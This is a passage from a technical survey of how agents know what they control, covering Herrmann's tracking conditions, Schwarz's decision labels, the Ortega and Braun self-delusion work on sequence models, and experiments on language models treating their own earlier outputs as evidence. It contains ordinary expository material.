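Often an agent can only make something more likely. Hyperion may try to avoid a fight, but Apollo might attack anyway. For such cases Herrmann defines weak desirability tracking, which requires for each alternative A a possible learning event L(E), again perhaps with E = ⊤, such that

1. U(A|E) > U(B|E) for every other alternative B,
2. P(A|L(E)) > P(A|E), and
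3. P(B|L(E)) ≤ P(B|E) for every other alternative B.

As before, no learning event may meet condition 1 for an alternative without also meeting condition 2.

Condition 2 compares learning E with E merely being true, because E may itself affect the alternatives. Suppose Artemis tends to restrain her brother, so that the probability of no fight is 0.6 if she comes. If the probability rises to 0.9 when Hyperion learns she is coming, only that increase is a sign of his influence.

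Condition 3 matters when there are more than two alternatives. Suppose three alternatives have utilities of 10, 9 and −100 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best alternative becomes more likely, but expected utility falls from −1.6 to −23.3. An agent that expected its efforts to have this result could hardly regard them as control.

Herrmann adds an optional requirement, U(A|E) = U(A|L(E)), for cases where the agent improves its prospects only by making a better alternative more likely. Hyperion would violate it if Phoebe charged for her answers, or if he could reuse them in a later battle.

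An agent may also believe that it can improve matters without being able to say how. Someone might expect things to go better if they hear a doctor's diagnosis than if the diagnosis is merely correct, with no idea yet what they would do about it. Herrmann's condition for this case mentions no alternatives at all. It requires that, for every E the agent might learn,

U(L(E)) > U(E)

Herrmann concedes that someone who simply enjoys knowing the truth would meet this condition too.

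### Is tracking enough?

Herrmann compares these conditions with the principle of reflection, which requires an agent's present credence to equal its expected future credence. An agent that violates reflection does not expect to learn rationally, but an agent can satisfy it by accident. Similarly, failing the tracking test is meant to show that an agent does not see itself as in control, but passing may be only a symptom of control, and Herrmann leaves open whether it is sufficient.

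Passing the strong test does not seem to be enough to show that an agent is in control. Suppose Hyperion's general gives all the orders, wants exactly what Hyperion wants, and can read in Hyperion's face what Phoebe has told him. Hyperion's credences then pass the strong test, even though he knows that the general decides.

Herrmann considers two ways of strengthening the test. The first, based on a remark of Ramsey's, requires the agent to regard the alternatives as independent of everything in the past. By definition, this would rule out any evidence about a past prediction, and Herrmann thinks it is far too restrictive. The second replaces conditional probabilities with causal ones, so that learning must bring about the change. This would not exclude the case of the general, because what Hyperion learns affects his face, which in turn causes the orders.

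Joyce requires an agent to be sure that its decision would bring about the act. This would exclude the general, because Hyperion's decisions cause nothing here. Herrmann objects that Joyce applies the idea even to decisions the agent is certain it will not make, which credits the agent with a power that makes no difference to what it expects to happen.

Strong tracking does not seem strictly necessary either. Change the example so that standing aside is worth 4 if Artemis joins, and Phoebe answers only one time in ten. If she ignores Hyperion, fighting is worth 2 and standing aside 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he still fights. He stands aside only after hearing that Artemis is coming, which has probability 0.04, and this gives

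U(stand aside|⊤) = 4

U(fight|⊤) = (0.36 × (−10) + 0.6 × 10) / 0.96 = 2.5

Standing aside is now more desirable given ⊤, yet Hyperion is certain to fight if he learns nothing. He fails the test although he is rational and fully in control. He fails because U(A|E) depends on the circumstances in which he would do A, which can differ from what he knows when he chooses. Using U(A|L(E)) instead would not help, because he is certain not to stand aside after learning nothing, which leaves the value of standing aside undefined. Tracking is therefore a good sign of control in ordinary cases, but an agent can have either one without the other.

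### Options as labels

*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) bases its account of control on the mechanism that turns beliefs and desires into behaviour. It defines a decision as an internal state that controls what the agent does. A decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs or desires, and the agent can do whatever some available decision would bring about. A person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, but a hiker at a junction will go left or right depending on their beliefs and desires. Control in this sense is a fact about the agent, whereas Herrmann's test depends only on the agent's opinions.

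The agent still needs a way to represent its options, and ordinary descriptions tend to include facts the agent doesn't control. Suppose someone finds a berry that is probably a blueberry but may be poisonous. "I eat a blueberry" is a bad description of the option, because its expected utility leaves out the chance of poison. Even "I raise my arm" is true only if the arm works. If it counted as an option, someone who dreaded paralysis would have a reason to raise an arm simply because a paralysed person couldn't.

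Describing options as decisions, such as "I decide to raise my arm", can be too coarse. An expert marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and the rifle, and in effect chooses among thousands of slightly different postures, all of which fit the description "I decide to shoot at the target". Jeffrey suggested representing an option as a set of probabilities instead. A robot might have the option of moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is slippery, the probabilities might change to 0.5 each. Schwarz thinks this is partly right, but asks how the robot would work out which probabilities go with which motor command.

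His solution gives each control state X a label X* in the agent's probability space, and the label does not describe anything. When the agent chooses X*, it becomes certain of X*, and the mechanism produces X. The robot learns from experience what tends to follow, such as a movement to the left nine times out of ten, and when this fails.

This explains how an agent could discover the effects of its options, but its architecture determines what those options are. An agent can also have a label for a decision it cannot make, as when a demon will strike it down as soon as it starts to decide to turn left. Schwarz sets such cases aside and restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions. He suggests that the labels may explain why people think of choices as interventions, since a label has no logical connection with any ordinary fact, but he does not claim to have shown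 that this view of choices is correct.

### Control without independence

An agent can control an act that is still evidence about a state. Suppose an evidential agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who foresees either choice with 90 per cent accuracy. Any money in the opaque box has a 0.1 probability of being counterfeit. An inspector will report half of all counterfeits before the agent chooses, and never raises a false alarm. The agent will take both boxes if it hears that the money is counterfeit, and otherwise only the opaque one, so its choice is evidence about whether the money is counterfeit.

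This agent satisfies strong desirability tracking. If the money is counterfeit, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars and taking one is worth nothing, and the agent is certain to take both if it learns this. Given ⊤, taking one box is worth 0.9 × (0.9/0.95) × 1,000,000, or about 853,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars, because the agent takes both only after a report. It is certain to take one box if it learns nothing. The probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is still 0.9 given that the agent takes one box and 0.1 given that it takes both, so control has not made the prediction evidentially independent of the act. The dependence disappears once the agent knows whether there is a report, but only because it is then certain of its act.

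A causal agent in a similar situation fails the test. Suppose the money is genuine, but taking both boxes has a 0.1 probability of incurring a $2,000 fee, and the agent learns of half of such fees in advance. It takes both boxes unless it learns of a fee. Given ⊤, taking one box has an evidential value of $900,000 and taking both about $101,000, yet the agent is certain to take both if it learns nothing. It controls its choice as fully as the evidential agent does, but it fails because Herrmann's test measures desirability by EDT's formula. Herrmann leaves open whether a causal version of the test should also use a causal measure of desirability.

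Schwarz's labels do not guarantee independence either. A label X* is logically independent of ordinary propositions, but to be useful it must be probabilistically dependent on some of them, because otherwise the agent could not learn what X* does. A robot might find the million in 90 per cent of the cases in which it chose the label for taking one box. It has the same kind of evidence that choosing another label moves it to the left. The robot cannot tell from the labels alone that its choice causes the movement but is only a sign that the million is there.

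### Learning by doing nothing

Learning systems face a practical form of this problem because what they observe depends on both their own acts and outside events. The biologist Erich von Holst pointed out that the same receptors respond whether someone shakes a branch or rests a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking. On a standard theory, an animal predicts the sensory effects of its own movement and attributes any difference from the prediction to the world. But the theory leaves open how the animal learns to predict only its own effects when its experience always mixes them with the effects of outside events. For example, one two-legged robot that learned to walk on flat ground counted the effect of gravity among the effects of its own movements, so it would have misjudged its steps on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

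Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, used inaction as a baseline. Let x be the current observation and x′ the next one. The part of the change that an act a causes is

E[x′ | do(a), x] − E[x′ | do(nothing), x]

A neural network estimates the change that would follow if the agent did nothing, and the further change due to the act. Training adjusts the network until the two estimates add up to the actual change. The network learns to make the first estimate from cases where the agent does nothing, and extrapolates to cases where the agent acts.

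The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right or leaving it alone, and the network correctly attributed the pull of gravity to the world. In the second, the Atari game Freeway, it separated the movement of the agent's chicken from that of the passing cars. In the third, the agent turned its head while standing on a platform that also rotated. The network could estimate both rotations even when they cancelled out, although the platform's colour indicated which way it was about to turn.

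The method requires someone to choose the act that counts as doing nothing, and it covers only effects on the next observation. It also assumes that the agent's act depends only on what it currently observes, which rules out hidden confounders. Suppose an act moves an object by 2 units, and a hidden gust of wind moves it by 1 unit and also triggers the act. If the agent acts only when there is a gust, the object moves by 3 units when the agent acts and not at all when it does nothing, so the method attributes all 3 units to the agent. Wilkins and Stathis recognise this problem and note that it may occur in animals, whose bodies can influence their acts in ways they do not observe.

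### A network that predicts its own effects

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, studied how the distinction might develop in a very small recurrent network, which carries an internal state of 192 numbers from one step to the next. The network predicted a signal with four channels, one of which its own action altered. In a comparison network, Ye replaced the action with random noise that had the same mean, variance and correlation over time but did not depend on the network's state. When Ye disconnected the action for 2,000 steps, the original network recovered to 74.8 per cent of its earlier accuracy and the comparison network to 57.2 per cent.

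In a second experiment, Ye also trained the networks to represent whether they were currently acting. A classifier could read this from the internal state with 95.3 per cent accuracy for the network that controlled its action and 91.9 per cent for the control. Ye then removed this training signal, froze all the parameters and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was then 94.9 per cent for the first network and 53.9 per cent, close to chance, for the control. This shows that the control's representation was less robust. It does not establish Ye's conclusion that a system keeps a representation of its own activity only if it is useful for prediction, because training could not have discarded a useless representation while the parameters were frozen.

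The ability to predict an action's effects also did not ensure that the network remembered the action. A classifier detected only 12.3 per cent of the moments at which the network had recently stopped acting. When Ye added a running average of the size of recent actions to the network's input, the figure rose to 56.5 per cent. The increase is not very surprising, because the average itself largely indicates whether the network has recently stopped acting.

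Ye measures a system's influence by "agency gain", the prediction error of a model that does not know the system's action minus the error of one that does. Over five runs, knowing the action reduced the error by 84.1 per cent on average. When Ye trained the system directly to increase this gain, its action became nearly constant and the gain vanished, because a model can account for a constant action without being told it. Most of the other results come from a single run, and all of them come from simple artificial signals.

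Agency gain can be positive even when an act has no effect. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full half the time, and a model predicts its contents, coded as 1 for full and 0 for empty. Without the agent's choice as an input, the model's best prediction is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Given the choice, it can predict 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, which reduces the error to 0.09. The gain is 0.16, although the choice does not affect what is in the box.

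Ye also checks for causal influence by feeding the model a false value for the action and measuring how much the prediction error grows. In the Newcomb example, setting this input to "takes both boxes" in every case raises the error from 0.09 to 0.41. This check changes the model's input, not the agent's action, so it shows only that the model's predictions depend on that input. Ye designed the experiments so that the action does change the signal. A system that had to discover this itself would need to vary its action independently of anything else that might influence the signal.

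## Sequence models that take their own outputs as evidence

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models learn to do this from text, and other sequence models learn from recordings of drivers, robot operators or game players. These recordings alternate between actions and observations, and the model learns how probable each action is given everything that came before it. If someone samples an action according to these probabilities and carries it out, the model has become an agent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves and can therefore play chess by making the moves it predicts.

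When a sequence model acts by sampling from its own predictions, its output distribution is both a forecast of its next action and a policy. The forecast cannot be wrong, because an action given a probability of 0.7 is one that the system will take 70 per cent of the time. Spohn wanted to keep probabilities of acts out of decision models because they serve no purpose there, but this system uses them to select its act. The model can still be wrong about what will happen after the act, because it learned what usually follows each action from people who may have had information that it lacks.

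### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the danger with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Let s be the box with the prize, a the box opened, and e what is found inside. The causal graph is the one used earlier for Newcomb's problem, with arrows from s to a, from s to e and from a to e.

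While the expert is playing, the model predicts well. At first it gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1,

P(s = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

so the model is certain that the prize is in box 1, and it is right.

Now suppose the model plays instead, and samples "box 1". If it conditions on this action, the same calculation makes it certain that the prize is in box 1. If it had sampled "box 2", it would have been equally certain of box 2. In fact it will find the frog half the time. Treating the action as an intervention removes the arrow from s to a, which gives

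P(s = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty self-delusion. A larger model or more records of the same kind would not remove it, because the model already describes experts accurately.

Ordinary conditioning also gives the correct answer if we correctly describe how the action was produced. The expert's action depended on where the prize was, but the model's action depended on a random number independent of the prize, so the probability of sampling "box 1" was 0.5 wherever the prize was. With this likelihood, Bayes' theorem leaves the probability of s at 0.5. Self-delusion therefore comes from using the expert's likelihood for an action that the expert didn't choose. Treating the action as an intervention is correct here because the system samples it independently of the prize. It would be wrong if someone had copied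 the random numbers and used them to decide where to place the prize.

The result also depends on the direction of the causal arrows. Ortega and colleagues consider a different story, in which the action comes first and determines where the prize is. Then do(a = 1) guarantees that the prize is in box 1. Both stories fit the expert's records equally well, so the records alone cannot determine which calculation the model should use.

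### Dropping the likelihood of one's own acts

Once the agent has acted and seen the result, the two ways of updating are

P(s | a, e) ∝ P(s) · P(a|s) · P(e|s, a)

P(s | do(a), e) ∝ P(s) · P(e|s, a)

where ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The only difference is that the intervention drops P(a|s), the likelihood of the agent's own act. The act still appears in P(e|s, a), because the agent must know what it did to interpret what happened next. It learns from the effects of its acts but not from having chosen them.

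Conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same update if the model's input includes everything relevant that the expert saw. If the input shows that the prize is in box 1, the model copies the expert, opens box 1 and predicts the prize either way. Its act adds no information about s because the input already reveals s, just as taking a drug reveals nothing to a patient who already knows how ill she is. The same holds if the input reveals s indirectly. A driving model's cameras may capture nearly everything that mattered to the drivers it learned from. But if some of them braked for sirens and the recordings have no sound, a model that happens to brake may treat its braking as evidence that an ambulance is coming.

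Self-delusion can sustain itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Conditioning on the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best, rather than arm 1, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together the two updates double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing on it. A model that treats the pull as an intervention applies only the factor of 1/3 and becomes less confident.

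Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong arm, and in one of them the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five rounds in total. In all three intervening runs, the model was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. The runs are more repetitive than the stated probabilities suggest, since even a model certain which arm is best should pull it only 60 per cent of the time. The calculation of the odds is therefore better evidence for the trap than the runs are.

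### Deriving the rule

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already derived this update from a design problem. A designer has a set of possible environments and an expert controller for each. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, and wants one agent that behaves as much as possible like the right expert. Ortega and Braun measure the difference between the agent and the expert by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sequence with the agent's probabilities instead of the expert's.

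If the agent only watches, the best solution is the standard Bayesian one, which gives each expert a weight and updates the weights on every symbol in the sequence. But an agent that acts produces some of those symbols itself. Ortega and Braun compare such an agent to a statistician who observes x₁, fits a model and uses it to simulate the next value, x₂. She would not treat x₂ as new data about the source. If the source then produces x₃ in response to x₂, she can't simply delete x₂, because she needs it to calculate the likelihood of x₃. But she should still leave out the likelihood of x₂ itself when she updates the model.

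Ortega and Braun therefore restate the design problem with the agent's past actions as interventions, and prove that it has a unique solution. Let m stand for an environment and its expert. After t rounds, the weight of m is

v(m) ∝ P(m) · P(e₁|m, a₁) · P(e₂|m, a₁, e₁, a₂) · … · P(eₜ|m, a₁, e₁, …, aₜ)

Only observations change the weights. To act, the agent picks an expert at random according to the weights and does what that expert would do, a method known as Thompson sampling. In the prize-or-frog problem, the agent might suppose for a moment that the prize is in box 1 and open box 1. Self-delusion occurs if the agent then treats this supposition as something it has learned.

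Ortega and Braun assume that actions are interventions when they set up the problem, so this theorem does not prove it. They justify the assumption by saying that an agent's actions carry no information about the environment. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) gives this idea a basis in game theory. The agent plays against a world that can make secret moves. Under the rules of the game, the agent knows that these moves occur but cannot see them, so its actions are independent of them, given what it has seen.

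The rule does not guarantee that the agent will end up behaving like the right expert. Suppose two hypotheses about a maze agree on the left half and differ on the right. An agent that only follows policies that stay on the left will never find out which is true. Ortega and Braun prove convergence under extra conditions, one of which limits how far the accumulated evidence may deviate from its average.

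### Text written by people who knew more

For a language model, the hidden state includes whatever the writers of its training text knew and intended. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is answering a question about a research paper and guesses that the author is "Maxwell". In the training data, people who named an author usually knew the name, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeats the name with more confidence.

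Ortega and colleagues set out the correct update for a sequence of three words in which a person supplies x₁ and x₃ and the model generates x₂:

P(s | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(s) · P(x₁|s) · P(x₃|s, x₁, x₂)

The model can still use x₂ to interpret the person's reply and to continue the text grammatically, but it must not infer from x₂ that the writer knew something.

An ordinary sequence model isn't told who produced the words it receives, so it can't apply this formula. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, in which the model predicts the expert's next action, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who can see the hidden state, then reveals what they would have done, and training makes that action more probable. The model's own action stays in the history, but because that action is unrelated to the hidden state, the model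 learns not to treat it as evidence.

This method needs an expert who is present during training. If the model's action differs from the one in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that contains the model's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been in a different box in that recording. A model can learn to predict from recordings alone, but without further assumptions about the hidden state it cannot learn how to treat its own actions.

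### Expecting one's later acts to be poor

A Decision Transformer is a sequence model, trained on games or control tasks, that takes the desired result as part of its input and predicts the actions of a player who achieved it. Ortega and colleagues warn that setting the goal is also an act, so conditioning on it can produce self-delusion. Suppose that half the recorded players took a sure 6 dollars and half took a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing. Every player who won 10 dollars had gambled, so a model given 10 dollars as its goal will always gamble, although the gamble is worth only 5 dollars on average. It does so because conditioning on the goal amounts to assuming that the coin will land the right way.

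Douglas and colleagues identify another problem, which arises even when there is no hidden state. In their three-card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds win for certain. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins with probability 0.5, and every other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds. But suppose that a model learns from players who choose at random. After an initial diamond, these players win with probability 1/4, because they must choose two more diamonds by luck. Conditional on winning, the probability of an initial diamond is

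P(diamond | win) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

When asked for a win, the model therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more, since that is the only way to win from there. It tends to avoid the diamond because the players in its data often failed to follow a diamond with two more.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model assesses its first act as if the average recorded player would choose the later ones. To solve the problem, it needs to predict its own later acts correctly. Treating the first act as an intervention would not help, because the random players win a quarter of the time after a diamond whether we condition on the first act or intervene on it.

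A model can be retrained repeatedly on the games it has played and won. In the three-card game, this raises the probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, because a diamond now always leads to a win and a heart only half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability and the game has limited length, finitely many states and actions, all states visible, and a win or loss at the end. They also show that retraining on actions chosen without the hidden information removes self-delusion.

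Douglas and colleagues tested both repairs on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the first experiment, a player opened a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five changed. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so whenever they flipped one of the last five switches, it ended up in the right position. The model learned to predict that its own flips would be right too. The researchers used relative entropy to measure the gap between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. Training the model on its own games, with failures labelled as such, reduced the gap from 1.3863 to 0.1773.

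The model's accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, which is unsurprising because nothing it observed revealed the last five digits. A model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05 per cent of the time, so nearly all of the first model's skill came from the experts' records. Practice mainly corrected its predictions.

The second experiment used noughts and crosses. The model learned from all 255,168 possible games and then, conditioned on winning, played against a random opponent. Douglas and colleagues twice retrained it on games of its own in which it moved first. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average scores were:

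| | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 |

The scores improved, but the measured incoherence did not fall steadily. For the player moving first, it was 4.48 before retraining, 4.05 after one round and 4.63 after two. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. Still, the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that it removes incoherence.

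### Imitation without rewards

If an agent's own acts are never evidence, it needs another way to learn how to act. Two hypotheses may agree about how the world responds to every act and disagree only about which act comes next. No response from the world could then favour one over the other. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes that agents learn how to act from demonstrations. The agent observes another person's acts, so they count as evidence in the ordinary way.

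Ortega's agent considers every computer program that could generate a whole history of actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. It updates the weights only on the observations. To act, it samples from the programs' combined prediction of the next action.

The agent may be able to tell when it is watching and when it must act. Programs that agree about all the demonstrations can then disagree about what to do on the agent's own turns, and its past actions can't show which program is right. Ortega's solution is to toss a coin to decide whether the world or the agent fills each place, and to hide the result until the agent has committed to a prediction. As in a randomised trial, the random assignment makes the places that the world fills a fair sample of all the places.

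Under these conditions, Ortega proves that the agent deviates only finitely often, by more than any given amount, from what the world would have written in its place. If there is one right action each time, the expected number of mistakes is at most

r · (−ln w)

where w is the initial weight of the program that describes the world, and r is the largest value of the odds that the agent, rather than the world, gets to write. If that weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the coin is fair, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average. If it fills nine places out of ten, the limit is about 624.

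No computer could run this agent exactly, because it would have to consider every program. The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet in practice. It can fail to hold if the coin toss is related to the missing action, or if the agent can detect whose turn it is. Chat models usually receive markers that show whose turn it is, so the theorem doesn't apply to them without modification.

### What language models do with their own words

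Experiments in 2025 and 2026 altered the record of language models' earlier outputs and measured the effect on their later ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the researchers put more errors into the earlier turns. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as errors were added.

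The output distribution's double role as prediction and policy explains this well. A transcript full of arithmetic mistakes probably has a careless author, so a good predictor should predict more mistakes. Because the model also acts on that prediction, it makes more mistakes itself. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that models condition on their own past behaviour to produce the most likely continuation.

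*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in the commercial models GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five earlier turns with faulty code reduced their coding accuracy by 36 per cent on average. Nam and colleagues also asked seven smaller models multiple-choice science questions after showing them the same answer up to ten times as their own earlier reply. Gemma-2-9B normally varied its answers, but after ten repetitions it gave the same answer to a question in all 50 attempts. A model would behave like this if it treated each repetition as new evidence about the correct answer. If it treated its earlier replies as interventions, the repetitions would add no evidence.

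Models sometimes trust a statement more when it is presented as their own than when it is attributed to someone else. On controversial claims, Nam and colleagues found that 28 per cent of responses switched sides when the opposite view appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and 18 per cent when it appeared as the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, models used 179.5 and 73.6 per cent more words that signal a correction when errors were presented as coming from outside than when they were in the model's own output. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models were more reluctant to change an answer if they could see that they had given it, and that simple copying did not explain this.

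Self-delusion alone predicts that a model will trust its own words only as much as it would trust the same words from the people it imitates. It could explain the extra trust if the assistant's replies in the training data were more reliable than the users' suggestions. But training may also have rewarded consistency for its own sake, and these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

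One unsupported sentence can change a model's action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that a second look, which never took place, had shown a different move to be correct. The model switched to the suggested move whenever it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 0.95.

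Other results show that errors do not always spread. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in reasoning that had led to a correct answer and let the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3 per cent of cases, corrected the error in 26.9 per cent and ended with a wrong answer in 27.8 per cent. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model sometimes recovered from an inserted error. R1, a reasoning model, recovered much more often than the others. The others' success rates fell on average by 41.7 per cent for models above 30 billion parameters and by 78.1 per cent for smaller ones.

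An error can still influence a model that has noticed it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examined cases in which models had correctly judged an earlier draft to be wrong, and found that their new attempts at a number puzzle still tended to resemble the draft. Some Nemotron models did as well as they would have without the draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse.

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote or selected the text presented as the model's own. This is a fair test of how a model uses its earlier outputs, because the model receives the same words whether or not it generated them. The test doesn't show how often a model's own errors lead to further errors in normal use, where those errors may be of a different kind.

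A model should still treat some of its own outputs as evidence. When it works out that 17 × 23 = 391 and writes this down, later steps should rely on that line because it records the result of a calculation. Ortega and Braun's rule assumes that an action carries no information beyond the history that produced it. This assumption holds for a random guess, but it fails for a calculation when the system has limited computing power and may not be able to repeat the work at each step.

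Earlier replies often matter less in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange. The answers were often about as good with roughly an eighth of the text, and in some cases the full history had carried errors forward. Sinha and colleagues also found that removing the history reduced the effect of past errors in their adding task. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

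Training on the model's own attempts appears to help more. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 of the adding task whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, and that it may also have helped that the models worked without the reasoning from their earlier turns. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), small models tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their history, much like the model that kept pulling arm 3. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced the share of these choices from 70 to 35 per cent.

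Training on artificial errors has had mixed results. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to detect and correct them. The models hardly improved, and they often repeated mistakes even after detecting them. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between the artificial errors and those the models make themselves. Nam and colleagues combined artificial errors with reinforcement learning, and accuracy after misleading earlier replies was 43 per cent higher than with reinforcement learning alone. But the trained models did not reliably get better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts.

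## When learning by acting justifies the intervention reading

Training a model on its own attempts made it less likely to treat its own outputs as evidence. Reinforcement learning gives a general reason to expect this. In this kind of training, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each act for each input. Learning is online if the agent learns from the results of its own acts, and offline if it learns from existing records, usually of someone else's acts.

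*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) argues that an online learner can predict the effects of its acts without a separate causal model. The conditional probabilities it estimates from experience are already causal, because no factor hidden from the learner influences both its acts and its rewards.

### Why the agent's own data are causal

Let o be the agent's input, including anything it remembers, and let s be everything relevant that it does not observe. It chooses an act a and receives a reward r. If the policy uses only o, then

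P(s, o, a, r) = P(s, o) · P(a|o) · P(r|s, o, a)

By Bayes' theorem, what the act reveals about s is

P(s|o, a) = P(s, o) · P(a|o) / Σ P(s, o) · P(a|o) = P(s|o)

where the sum runs over s. The factor P(a|o) cancels because it doesn't depend on s, just as the probability of acting on a craving cancelled in the tickle defence. It follows that

P(r|o, a) = Σ P(s|o) · P(r|s, o, a) = P(r|o, do(a))

so conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same answer.

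A randomised trial works for the same reason. In the simplest trial, patients are given the drug or not by coin toss. An agent whose policy depends on its input is more like a trial in which patients with a fever have an 80 per cent chance of treatment and the others have a 20 per cent chance. The treated group will contain a larger share of feverish patients, so the overall recovery rates are misleading. But comparing treated with untreated patients among those with a fever, or among those without one, still measures the drug's effect.

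Records of another agent's acts lack this guarantee. In Schulte and Poupart's example, a player close to the goal shoots if and only if they are healthy. The player and the goalkeeper each have a 0.5 chance of being healthy, and a shot from close range scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. A healthy player who learns from experience will correctly expect a shot to score with probability 0.5. A coach whose match records omit the players' health will also find that half of the shots scored. But if the coach ordered a player to shoot, the probability of a goal would be only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because the player might be unwell.

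This mistake would also affect the coach's plans. Suppose the coach wants players near the goal to shoot half the time, whatever their health. When they don't shoot, the team keeps the ball near the goal half the time. If a shot scores with probability x, the expected number of goals V satisfies V = 0.5x + 0.25V. The coach's records give x = 0.5 and V = 1/3, but the correct values are x = 0.25 and V = 1/6.

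### Three conditions

The derivation depends on three conditions:

1. The data come from the agent's own acts. In another agent's records, the acts may have followed P(a|o, s), which does not cancel.
2. The model sees every input that shaped those acts. Otherwise, part of s influenced the agent's own choice.
3. The environment responds to the policy only through the acts. Otherwise, P(s, o) and P(r|s, o, a) may change when the policy does.

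The coach's data fail because they come from players who knew more than the coach. Someone else's records can be good enough if they contain everything that person used to decide. Schulte and Poupart give the example of AlphaGo, a program that first learned the board game Go from the games of human masters. Both players can see the whole board, so the masters had no hidden information to act on.

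Schulte and Poupart argue that online learning guarantees that the model has access to every relevant input, because an agent is "transparent to itself". This is true of a program that calculates its act from a stored input and a fresh random number. It is less clearly true of people, who often don't know what influenced them. A program can also fail this condition if it acts on a full camera image but learns only from a compressed copy.

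### When an inclination is evidence

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a casino that exploits influences its customers don't notice. It has two slot machines. Which one a gambler chooses depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino's sensors detect both, and the machines adjust their chances of paying out. The four situations are equally likely, and an asterisk marks the machine that gamblers choose in each:

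| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
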